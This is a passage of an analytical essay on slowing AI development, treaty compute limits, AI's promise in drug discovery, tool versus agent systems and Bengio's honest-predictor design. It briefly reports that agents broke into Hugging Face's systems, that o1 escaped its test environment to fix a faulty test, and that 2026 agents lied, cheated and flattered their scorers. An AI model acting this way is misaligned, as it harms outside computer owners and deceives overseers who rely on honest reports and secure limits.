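Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft of models. The first two steps can gain only as much time as the lead allows, and export controls are meant to lengthen that lead. But export controls also make the third step harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers, according to Alberto. In a game where mistrust causes the race, a measure that looks hostile can do more harm by reducing trust than good by gaining time.

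In November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. How AI is built therefore matters as well as whether it is built. This is a fair criticism of models that treat the risk as given, but it doesn't show that careful work can make the risk acceptable, which thezvi accuses him of asserting without argument.

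### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text of a possible treaty, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries alone would hold until the next competitor arrived, probably within a couple of years. On these estimates, the United States could not pause alone for the year or two that Amodei wants without losing its lead, so he needs either a longer lead or China's cooperation.

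Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join, some under pressure of sanctions. The treaty would limit the total number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ban would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing AI.

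Under the treaty, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more computing power outside monitored buildings than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit, above which training is monitored, and two years to reach the upper limit, above which it is banned. A small hidden group could therefore cross the lower limit easily, but would need years or many partners to cross the upper one.

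Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they let developers get more from the same number of calculations. If the calculations needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then in three years a training run within the legal limit could match one that now takes 27 times the limit. The MIRI team would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Research is harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count, because a promising idea may exist only in a few people's heads. The ban would also prohibit some harmless research.

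Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian power, but they think racing is worse. They admit that the political will does not yet exist, and they suggest building up to the treaty in stages. They say it would work if governments adopted it today, but advances in AI could make it less effective.

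If a country refused to comply, the coalition would disrupt its work on superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a related plan from 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. In that plan, rival states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. This might delay superintelligence, but a government that wrongly believed a rival was close to building it could start a war. Better verification would also make such mistakes less likely.

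Washington and Beijing have taken a much smaller first step. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it simply an AI dialogue. The channel would let one government ask the other about a suspicious attack before retaliating, but it would not reveal how many chips either is using to train its next model.

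## Are the benefits out of reach without it?

A country with no rival to fear might still build advanced AI because its leaders believe that nothing else can cure the sick. If this claim of indispensability is true, delay looks cruel. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the AI industry, introduced a podcast episode with the idea that if superintelligence can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is "essentially letting people die". The episode's guest disputed this idea.

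The full argument has four premises:

1. Some good, such as a cure for cancer, is extremely important.
2. Only advanced AI can deliver it.
3. Advanced AI would deliver it.
4. The costs and risks of building advanced AI are in proportion to the good.
5. So people should build advanced AI.

Curing diseases is important, but some cures would achieve less than others. Ending every death from cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in a rich country, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else. Slowing ageing would add much more, since age raises the risk of nearly every fatal disease.

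The claim that only advanced AI will cure cancer could mean that people will never cure it without AI, or that they will not cure it in time for today's patients. The second, weaker claim is easier to defend, but it means that AI's contribution is an earlier cure. For some diseases even the weaker claim is false. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the 1950s, yet it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in countries where health services fail to find and treat people who have it.

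Whether the cost is proportionate depends partly on the risk of catastrophe and partly on what else the same money and talent could achieve.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the best case that advanced AI is indispensable. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works by itself for weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls his predictions guesswork, but he thinks that within five to ten years of the system's arrival, biology would make progress that would take human scientists 50 to 100 years. He expects cancer deaths to fall by 95% or more and most mental illness to become curable, and he thinks the human lifespan could double to 150 years.

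Amodei observes that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. Some of the discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Amodei concludes that biology is short of talent, and that AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

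The CRISPR example is less clear than he suggests. Researchers worked out what the system was for in 2005, when they matched pieces of it to the DNA of viruses. They could not have done that before databases held enough viral DNA sequences, so the delay was partly a shortage of data. The list of discoveries also leaves out the clever ideas that failed.

Ten times as many discoveries might not mean ten times as much progress either. Suppose major discoveries account for half of all progress and everything else continues at its old pace. If the two halves add up, progress would be 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years' worth. But if every discovery has to pass through slower work that now takes up half the time, progress would be only 1.8 times as fast, and ten years would bring 18 years' worth. Amodei thinks that the rest of medicine mostly follows from the discoveries and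 that AI would speed up the slower work too.

Even if he is right, he has shown only that advanced AI would bring the cures sooner, not that they depend on it, because he compares it with what human biologists would achieve without it. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, which puts people on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace the rate would fall by 78% by 2100, and the 95% he hopes for would take about 150 years. Many millions of people would die because of the delay.

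His forecast for lifespan is the weakest. He calls a doubling "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but most of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, and hardly anyone lives past 115 even now. He accepts that slowing ageing would take different methods. Early tests of such methods need not take decades. If a drug cut the yearly risk of death among 70-year-olds from 2% to 1.6%, a trial of 10,000 people would probably detect the difference in about three and a half years. But no trial could show within a decade that the effect would last until people were 150.

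Some critics think Amodei's forecast is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter sees no reason why AI should stay only slightly above the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but thinks extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The dispute affects the cost premise, because if the commenter is right, people who build a system to cure cancer will soon have a superintelligence as well. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, along with a wide range of new dangers.

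### What narrow systems have delivered

Amodei's proof of principle is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind unveiled the decisive version in 2020. Laboratories often needed months or years to determine one shape, and had determined roughly 200,000 in half a century. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

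Amodei concedes that AlphaFold is a narrow tool. It is therefore also evidence against the claim that general AI systems are indispensable, since perhaps AI's most celebrated contribution to biology did not need one. But AlphaFold has not yet led to many new medicines. Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis of DeepMind founded to design drugs with such methods, has raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

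Other companies are further ahead, but by mid-November 2026 no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that, in a direct comparison with an approved rival, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients within 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rival's rate. Takeda, which owns the drug, expects the regulator's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

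Calling zasocitinib "AI-designed" is generous, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The drug acts on a protein that the approved rival already targeted, and patients would have had good pills without it. According to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026), zasocitinib cleared the skin of 25% and 33% of patients in two earlier trials. A newly approved competitor had achieved up to 32%, and another company reported more than 40%, though after 24 weeks instead of 16. Comparisons between separate trials are unreliable, but zasocitinib's added benefit is probably much smaller than its total benefit.

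Drug companies test a new medicine in three phases. Phase 1 checks mainly for safety, Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase 3 confirms the result in a larger group. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Between 80% and 90% passed Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically, but only about 40% passed Phase 2, roughly the usual rate.

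Other analysts make AI look better in Phase 2 by using a lower baseline. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data firm PitchBook compared the same 40% with an industry average of 29%, and PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* compares 45% with 29%. But PitchBook counted only ten completed trials by companies of this kind, and four successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

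Even a big improvement in the Phase 1 success rate is worth less than it seems. Suppose 100 ordinary drugs enter trials, 50 pass Phase 1, 20 of those pass Phase 2, and 12 win approval. That matches the industry's overall rate of about 12%, which KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success of human studies* reports. If AI raises the Phase 1 rate to 85% and changes nothing else, 34 drugs pass Phase 2 and about 20 win approval. But companies would still run about four Phase 2 trials for every drug approved, so AI would mostly save them Phase 1 trials, which are the cheapest.

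The biophysicist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt told a conference in Shanghai that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). A molecule can fit its target perfectly and still fail as a drug because the target has little to do with the disease.

### The steps that intelligence does not shorten

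How much faster could research go if AI did nearly all the thinking? Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, used a simple formula:

total time = (time that AI can compress ÷ speed-up) + time that it cannot.

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of thinking, writing and analysis and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting, for instance for cells to grow. If AI doubles the speed of everything else, which they consider realistic with current systems, the project takes 19.5 months. If it does the thinking, writing and analysis 100 times as fast and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project takes 3.6 months, three of them spent waiting. Without a way to avoid the waiting, no amount of intelligence could make the project more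 than 12 times as fast.

The larger speed-ups come from single tasks under good conditions, such as writing an encyclopaedia-style article in eight minutes, and many were reported by the developers themselves. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether the speed-ups were plausible. All seven who answered about experiment design thought the figure too high, and all eight expected that the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress. The sample was small, and the researchers were judging systems they had not seen. The formula also assumes scientists keep today's methods, whereas Amodei hopes AI will invent new ones, such as laboratory models of human tissue that replace years of animal experiments.

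In 2026, general systems have contributed most visibly to science in mathematics, partly because the work involves almost no waiting. A program can check a formal proof, whereas biologists have to wait for cells to grow. But mathematicians could not absorb the results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts nearly as quickly as the model wrote them, which is the limit that the biomedical researchers feared.

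Drug trials involve far more waiting than laboratory work does. A commenter on *The Costs of Caution*, an essay about the harm of delaying AI, pointed to the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists designed quickly but still had to test, manufacture and distribute. Moderna settled on its design in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any COVID-19 vaccine.

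Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He is right about the statistics. Researchers need nearly 700 patients in each group to detect a rise in the recovery rate from 10% to 15%, but only about a dozen if the drug raises it to 60%. Regulators would still want larger trials to look for rare side effects. Amodei also assumes that AI can find drugs that effective, which the Phase 2 results do not yet show.

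AI might also help companies avoid trials that are going to fail. KSL reports that the start-up BioinvestGPT used simulated patients to predict the results of prominent trials and was right in five cases out of six. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 11% of the time, so the record is promising but proves little. If it holds up, it will be another success for a specialised system. The drug industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, while investors put $8.4 billion into AI drug discovery in 2025, mostly for tasks the technology already does best, such as designing molecules.

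In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the institute, argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cancer cures more than a lack of intelligence does. She would expand the AI tools that already help cancer researchers, invest in the most promising biology and remove institutional obstacles, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026). Her employer campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so she has a stake in the conclusion, but Amodei's own list of limits also includes complexity and data. The two disagree about whether a much more intelligent system could get round those limits.

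### Climate change

The claim that advanced AI is indispensable is harder to defend for climate change, because people already have many of the tools they need. Solar panels and wind turbines are now among the cheapest sources of new electricity. Waits for planning permission and power lines, and disputes over who pays, often delay them.

The 2025 paper *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* uses climate change to challenge the case for superintelligence. It rejects the proposal that the world should accept higher emissions from data centres now because superintelligence will repair the climate later. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and should go all in on data centres. The paper grants that AGI might be worth some risk, but denies that superintelligence is near enough, or would be capable enough, to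 justify worsening known harms.

The paper first argues that intelligence is not a single scale. Bats and chimpanzees each have the abilities their own lives require, and neither would gain much from the other's. An AI system might therefore be superb at some tasks and lack the abilities that climate policy needs. A system with every possible ability would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need too much computing power and time to help. The paper also argues that climate change and poverty persist partly because solving them would require many self-interested parties to behave differently. A clever plan cannot make them do so, and any plan would have to be morally acceptable and arrive in time.

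The paper's doubts about capability are now dated. It says we have no good reason to assume that fluency in language can turn into scientific creativity, but language-based systems have since produced original mathematics. Its standard is also too high, since a system doesn't need every ability in order to invent a better battery.

The point about coordination is stronger, although technology can make cooperation easier. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it helped that manufacturers were close to having substitutes. If AI made clean steel cheaper than dirty steel, steelmakers would need much less persuading to switch, but an oil-exporting country would still not welcome losing its income.

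The paper is wrong to suggest that trying to build superintelligence could cause human extinction through climate change. Data centres produce only about 0.5% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. If the pursuit of superintelligence doubled that, a 5% chance of cutting the world's emissions by 10% for an equally long time would offset the increase on average. The added emissions are therefore a weak reason not to try, at least at today's scale. But narrow systems that forecast demand on power grids or search for new materials could also bring such cuts, so the gamble may be unnecessary even if it is favourable.

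### Would humanity stagnate without it?

Longtermists, who think the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, make a more ambitious version of the argument. They say that humanity could one day settle other star systems and live far better than we do, but only with technology that people cannot develop or run without advanced AI. Without it, humanity might remain on Earth for another 100,000 years, living about as well as now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid drove it extinct. That future might have only a billionth of the value that was possible. On this view, failing to develop advanced AI would be an existential catastrophe almost as bad as extinction, since it would permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

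The comparison only works if the failure is permanent. A delay of a few centuries would forfeit hardly any of a future that could last billions of years, as Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste". To lose nearly all of it, people would have to refrain from building advanced AI for the whole 100,000 years. If there were a 5% chance each century that people changed their minds, the chance of their refraining for all 1,000 centuries would be less than one in a billion trillion. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is inevitable has even less reason to fear that humanity will never build it.

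Stagnation could still happen in other ways. Drug development has been getting slower and more expensive for decades, and many researchers think that new ideas are getting harder to find in general. Birth rates are falling too. In a 2022 paper, Charles Jones showed that if ideas come from people and the population keeps shrinking, living standards eventually stop rising. AI systems that do research would be one way to avoid this. This argument is the best support for the claim that only advanced AI can deliver a great future. But the decline would take generations, during which people could raise birth rates, improve narrow tools or build advanced AI more carefully.

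The more urgent worry is that some other disaster will strike while people wait. People have little near-term need for advanced AI to protect them from natural disasters. In 2022 NASA used ordinary engineering to change a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. If humans can expect to last about a million years, like a typical mammal species, natural dangers carry roughly a 0.01% chance of extinction per century. Considering only these dangers, waiting a century would be worthwhile if it lowered the extinction risk from AI by more than 0.01 percentage points.

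Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are more dangerous than asteroids. An AI system that designed vaccines within hours might save humanity from a pandemic, and nobody can rule out that people will need such a system. But governments could do much more with existing tools, such as better air filters, stocks of good masks and routine sewage tests for new viruses. A general system that can design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus, so building it could make a pandemic more likely.

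Getting a superintelligence to secure the long-term future could be difficult even if it obeyed. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that it would be hard to give such a system sensible instructions. People can check whether a cancer drug works by seeing whether patients recover, but they have no similar test for the best future for humanity, and they may not agree on what it would be.

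### One disease, two uses of the same money

To be worth building, advanced AI has to do more good than the best alternative use of the same money and effort, including the use of today's AI tools. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a good example because AI has already produced a candidate drug for it. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow it.

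Insilico used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule, rentosertib. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that getting from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical tests took 18 months, instead of at least five or six years. Insilico announced the candidate in early 2021. The final trial began in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029, City News Service reports. Development and trials will therefore have taken almost nine years, and AI has saved far less time on them than on finding the candidate.

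The table gives the years from the start of research to the end of the final trial. In the two hypothetical rows for advanced AI, the AI finds a candidate instantly.

| Method | Finding a candidate | Development and trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional research | 5.5 | 9 | 14.5 |
| Today's AI tools | 1.5 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Advanced AI, same trials | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Advanced AI, faster trials | 0 | 5 | 5 |

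Today's tools save four years on a new drug. Unless advanced AI also shortened development and trials, it would save only another year and a half, so if it took longer than that to arrive, patients would get the drug sooner from researchers who started now.

Most drugs fail, so the chance of success matters as well as speed. Suppose a foundation can pay either for four candidates made with today's tools or for a share in building advanced AI and testing the drug it designs. If each of the four has a 20% chance of approval and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If other researchers would find an equally good drug in 25 years anyway, a success with today's tools comes 14.5 years early, and the expected gain is 0.59 × 14.5 ≈ 8.6 years of earlier treatment.

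Now suppose that advanced AI arrives in five years and its drug has a 90% chance of success. With trials as slow as today's, the drug comes 11 years early, for an expected gain of 9.9 years. With the faster trials, it comes 15 years early, for an expected gain of 13.5 years. But the foundation can't be sure that the system will arrive on time and work as hoped. For advanced AI to be the better choice, the chance of that would have to be above 86% with slow trials or 63% with fast ones.

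The result depends heavily on whether the four candidates are independent. If all of them were based on the same idea about what causes the disease, they might succeed or fail together. Their chance of producing a drug would then be 20%, and advanced AI would need only a 29% chance of succeeding, or 21% with fast trials. The claim that advanced AI is indispensable is therefore most plausible for poorly understood diseases, such as Alzheimer's, and least plausible where researchers have several promising ideas and too little money to test them.

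Money could also shorten the trials. The rentosertib trial has 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites. Each patient will take the drug or a placebo for a year, but the study will last more than three years, presumably in large part because recruiting patients takes time. If the foundation could save two years by adding sites, the expected gain from today's tools would rise to 9.7 years, and the 63% threshold would rise to 72%.

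The comparison so far has left out the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a good drug would save 50,000 lives a year. Even if advanced AI were certain to arrive, with fast trials it would bring the drug 4.9 years sooner (13.5 − 8.6), saving about 250,000 lives. A 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million expected deaths, so treating this one disease earlier could not justify the risk.

Supporters of advanced AI can fairly reply that a general system would work on every disease, while people would take the risk of building it only once. On these figures, the equivalent of about 33 such diseases would balance a 0.1% risk, and about 330 would balance a 1% risk. Cancer alone kills some ten million people a year, so the total could be large enough. But that total should include only the lives that would be lost without advanced AI. If narrow systems, more trials and better health care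 could save most of the same people, most of the gain would disappear, while the risk of building advanced AI would stay the same.

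## Which systems should be built

People do not have to accept or refuse all AI at once. A protein predictor and a superintelligence differ so much in what they add and what they put at risk that each needs its own decision. Five questions help to separate one proposed system from another:

1. What would it add over the best alternative use of the same money and effort?
2. On which conditions does that benefit depend, and who checks that they still hold?
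3. Who bears the risk, and do the same people benefit?
4. Did those people agree, directly or through a government that can act for them?
5. If it turns out badly, can its owners withdraw it and undo what it did?

People can build a system knowing less about it if they can withdraw it later. A system with a 60% chance of bringing the public $100 million in benefits and a 40% chance of doing $200 million of harm has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −$20 million, so nobody should build it if they could never withdraw it. But if a trial would reveal the harm early enough for the owners to stop after a tenth of it had happened, the expected value would be 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = $52 million.

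The table gives first answers for five kinds of system.

| System | Added benefit | Who bears the risk? | Did they agree? | Can its owners withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Large | Mainly its users | Mostly | Not published copies, but little harm follows |
| Coding agent with internet access | Measurable, smaller in finished software | Owners of any computer it can reach | No | Yes, but they cannot undo a break-in |
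| System that automates AI research | Unknown, perhaps enormous | Everyone, through its successors | No | Not the methods it has found |
| System that might suffer | Little over one that cannot suffer | The system itself | It could not | Yes, but shutting it down might harm it |
| Superintelligence | Unknown, perhaps enormous | Everyone | No | Probably not |

### Protein predictors and coding agents

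AlphaFold is easy to justify building. It has saved biologists months of work on many proteins. Its worth depends on its accuracy, and biologists can test any prediction that matters in the laboratory. The main danger to outsiders is that somebody uses such a tool to design a toxin. Google DeepMind had to consider misuse before publishing, because it cannot recall what it has published. When it announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it offered the model only through a website, which it could close at any time. After scientists complained that they could not check or build on the model, the company released the code for academic use in November, which made the model more useful to them but meant that DeepMind could no longer withdraw it.

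The programmer's employer gets most of the benefit of a coding agent, while other computer owners bear much of the risk. Hugging Face had not agreed to take on this risk when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Although OpenAI could stop the agents, it could not undo the intrusion.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems into five levels by how much control people hand over. At the first level, a program only displays a model's output. At the second, the model decides which branch of the program runs. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth it also decides whether to take another step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and her colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face, examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that more autonomy can make an agent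 more helpful but also makes breaches of privacy, safety and security more likely. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defends the same position.

Agents that write and run code seem useful, since programmers now pay a good deal for them. But Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, an agent that tests its code on a sealed machine is only partly autonomous, while the same agent with unrestricted internet access may be fully autonomous. Their rule against full autonomy therefore requires limits that the agent cannot change. That is reasonable, although the 2026 break-ins show how hard such limits are to enforce.

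They support the rule with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Officers discovered the mistake by comparing warning systems. A human check requires what those officers had, a second source of information and the authority to say no. A programmer who approves a change after reading only the agent's own summary has no second source.

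Using a coding agent and connecting it to the internet are separate decisions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI saved roughly $640 on each of about 14 extra pull requests per developer per month, or about $9,000 per developer per month, before the cost of reviewing them. If cutting agents off from the open internet reduced those savings by a tenth, the loss across 800 developers would be about $8.6 million a year. The connection would be worth having only if the expected damage to outsiders were less than that. A company has little reason to make this comparison carefully unless it has to pay for the damage.

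### Tools, services and a ban on one combination

An older proposal is to build systems that advise people but don't act themselves. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. *Tools versus agents* reproduces his definitions. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then shows people the result along with the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. In Karnofsky's example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Google Maps plans a route better than he can, but he decides whether to drive it. If someone asked a tool how to prevent human suffering, it might list killing everybody alongside curing all diseases, and a person would reject the first plan.

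The protection depends on how well the person understands the plan. A plan for curing all diseases might run to a million steps, and its summary might leave out a side effect that nobody thought to ask about. *Tools want to become agents* raises a further problem. If somebody asks for the best plan that uses the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI act.

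K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned the assumption that very capable AI would take the form of a single agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a superintelligence could do, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own. Having services develop other services was Drexler's answer to Bostrom's earlier objection, in *Superintelligence*, that an economy contains too many tasks for people to write special software for each, and that the tasks would change before the software was finished.

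Events since 2019 have only partly supported Drexler. As he expected, customers mostly buy AI for bounded tasks, but the same few general models perform those tasks. A collection of services can also include agents. A comment titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which Drexler wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".

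In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed that the law allow systems with one or two of three properties (autonomy, generality and high intelligence) and forbid systems that combine all three. AlphaFold, for example, has high intelligence in one field, and a self-driving car has autonomy and skill but can do little except drive. To enforce the rule, he proposed capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and capping how fast developers run a model. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm, with the heaviest liability on systems that come closest to combining the three properties, which would give companies a reason to weigh the risks and benefits of giving a system internet access.

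The three properties come in degrees, so lawmakers would have to decide how much of each is too much. A coding agent that can run for a day, use any website and write software better than most professionals already has a good deal of all three.

### Do agents displace tools?

Even if people preferred tool AIs, they might not be able to keep using them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools.

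One reason to remove human reviewers from AI systems is speed. Human checks limit how fast the whole process can run, so the pressure to remove them grows as the AI gets better. If an agent takes nine minutes to do a task and a person takes one minute to review it, removing the review saves a tenth of the total time. If the agent takes only 54 seconds, removing the review cuts the total time by more than half. The person may also stop improving the results. Teams of humans and chess programs once beat programs playing alone, but Gwern writes that by about 2007 the humans were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

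His other reason is that agents learn better. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can limit itself to giving advice. It can also choose which data to study and try things out. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves and went beyond it only by playing against itself. A system that learns from a fixed set of human examples gets no data on situations that competent people avoid.

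Current use mostly supports the first reason. Programmers have moved from tools that complete a line of code to agents that finish whole tasks, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, people now review a smaller share of the changes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the prohibitionist book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the trend to user demand. It adds that training systems to be effective also tends to make them behave more like agents, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

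The second reason gives limited support for building general agents that act on the world, because developers could get much of the gain from trial and error in closed settings. A program can choose which pictures to learn from, or play millions of games of Go, without access to anybody's bank account. AlphaGo could act only on a Go board, so it could do no harm elsewhere. Defenders of prediction also argue that language models get most of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, and that trial and error refines it afterwards.

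Markets also operate within laws. Airliners still carry two pilots, although the autopilot does most of the flying, because regulators require them. Gwern doubts that the pilots still make flying safer, but their presence shows that a rule can keep people involved for decades despite economic pressure to remove them. Trading firms let programs buy and sell faster than anybody can follow, but limit what the programs may trade. When such limits failed at the American firm Knight Capital in 2012, a faulty program lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Such rules are harder to keep between hostile states, because a state that removes its human checks may gain a military advantage.

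*LLMs as a planning overhang* draws the opposite lesson from the claim that agents are coming anyway. If companies spend years improving tools that plan, the first strong agent will inherit all that planning ability at once. It may be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools, so that people meet agents while they are still weak. This follows only if nobody can restrain agents, and the 2026 break-ins suggest that agents are already past the weak stage. The worry is still sound, because by Karnofsky's definitions a tool and an agent differ only in their last step, so anybody with a good tool can build an agent by adding a program that carries out the tool's advice. A policy that permits tools and restricts agents has to control that step too.

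### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Yoshua Bengio attributes the misbehaviour of AI agents in 2026 to two stages of their training. Models first learn to imitate text written by people, who were pursuing goals when they wrote it. Trial and error then strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including flattery and cheating that the scorers fail to notice. He expects more capable models to behave worse unless developers change how they train them.

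In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative to AI agents called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. They expect it to help scientists, check what agents propose to do, and help researchers build smarter systems safely. They also claim that it would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single correct answer and extra computing would bring the system closer to it.

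A fuller design followed in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

1. Software converts the training data into statements that are either true or false, and records most text as claims. "This website says the herb cures cancer" is true even if the herb is useless.
2. A model learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given all the others. To explain why a thousand websites praise the herb, it has to consider both that the herb works and that the websites copied one another.
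3. When someone asks a question, the system estimates how likely its own answer is to cause harm. If answering is too much more dangerous than staying silent, it withholds the answer.

The training never scores the model on what happens in the world after it answers, so it gives the model no push towards answers that change the world in some preferred direction. Bengio and colleagues turn this into a bound. In simplified form,

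chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training target equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied the share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

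They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong safety judgements that fit together, as a successful fraud takes many consistent lies. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training selects for such a pattern except by accident. These are theoretical arguments, and the result is only as good as the two numbers. The proof also leaves out several dangers:

- people who misuse an honest predictor;
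- honest mistakes caused by too little data;
- questions designed to trick the system;
- agents that somebody builds around it.

Bengio and colleagues also do not provide a finished method for the first stage, on which the rest depends. If the software recorded a popular falsehood as a fact, the model would learn it as a fact.

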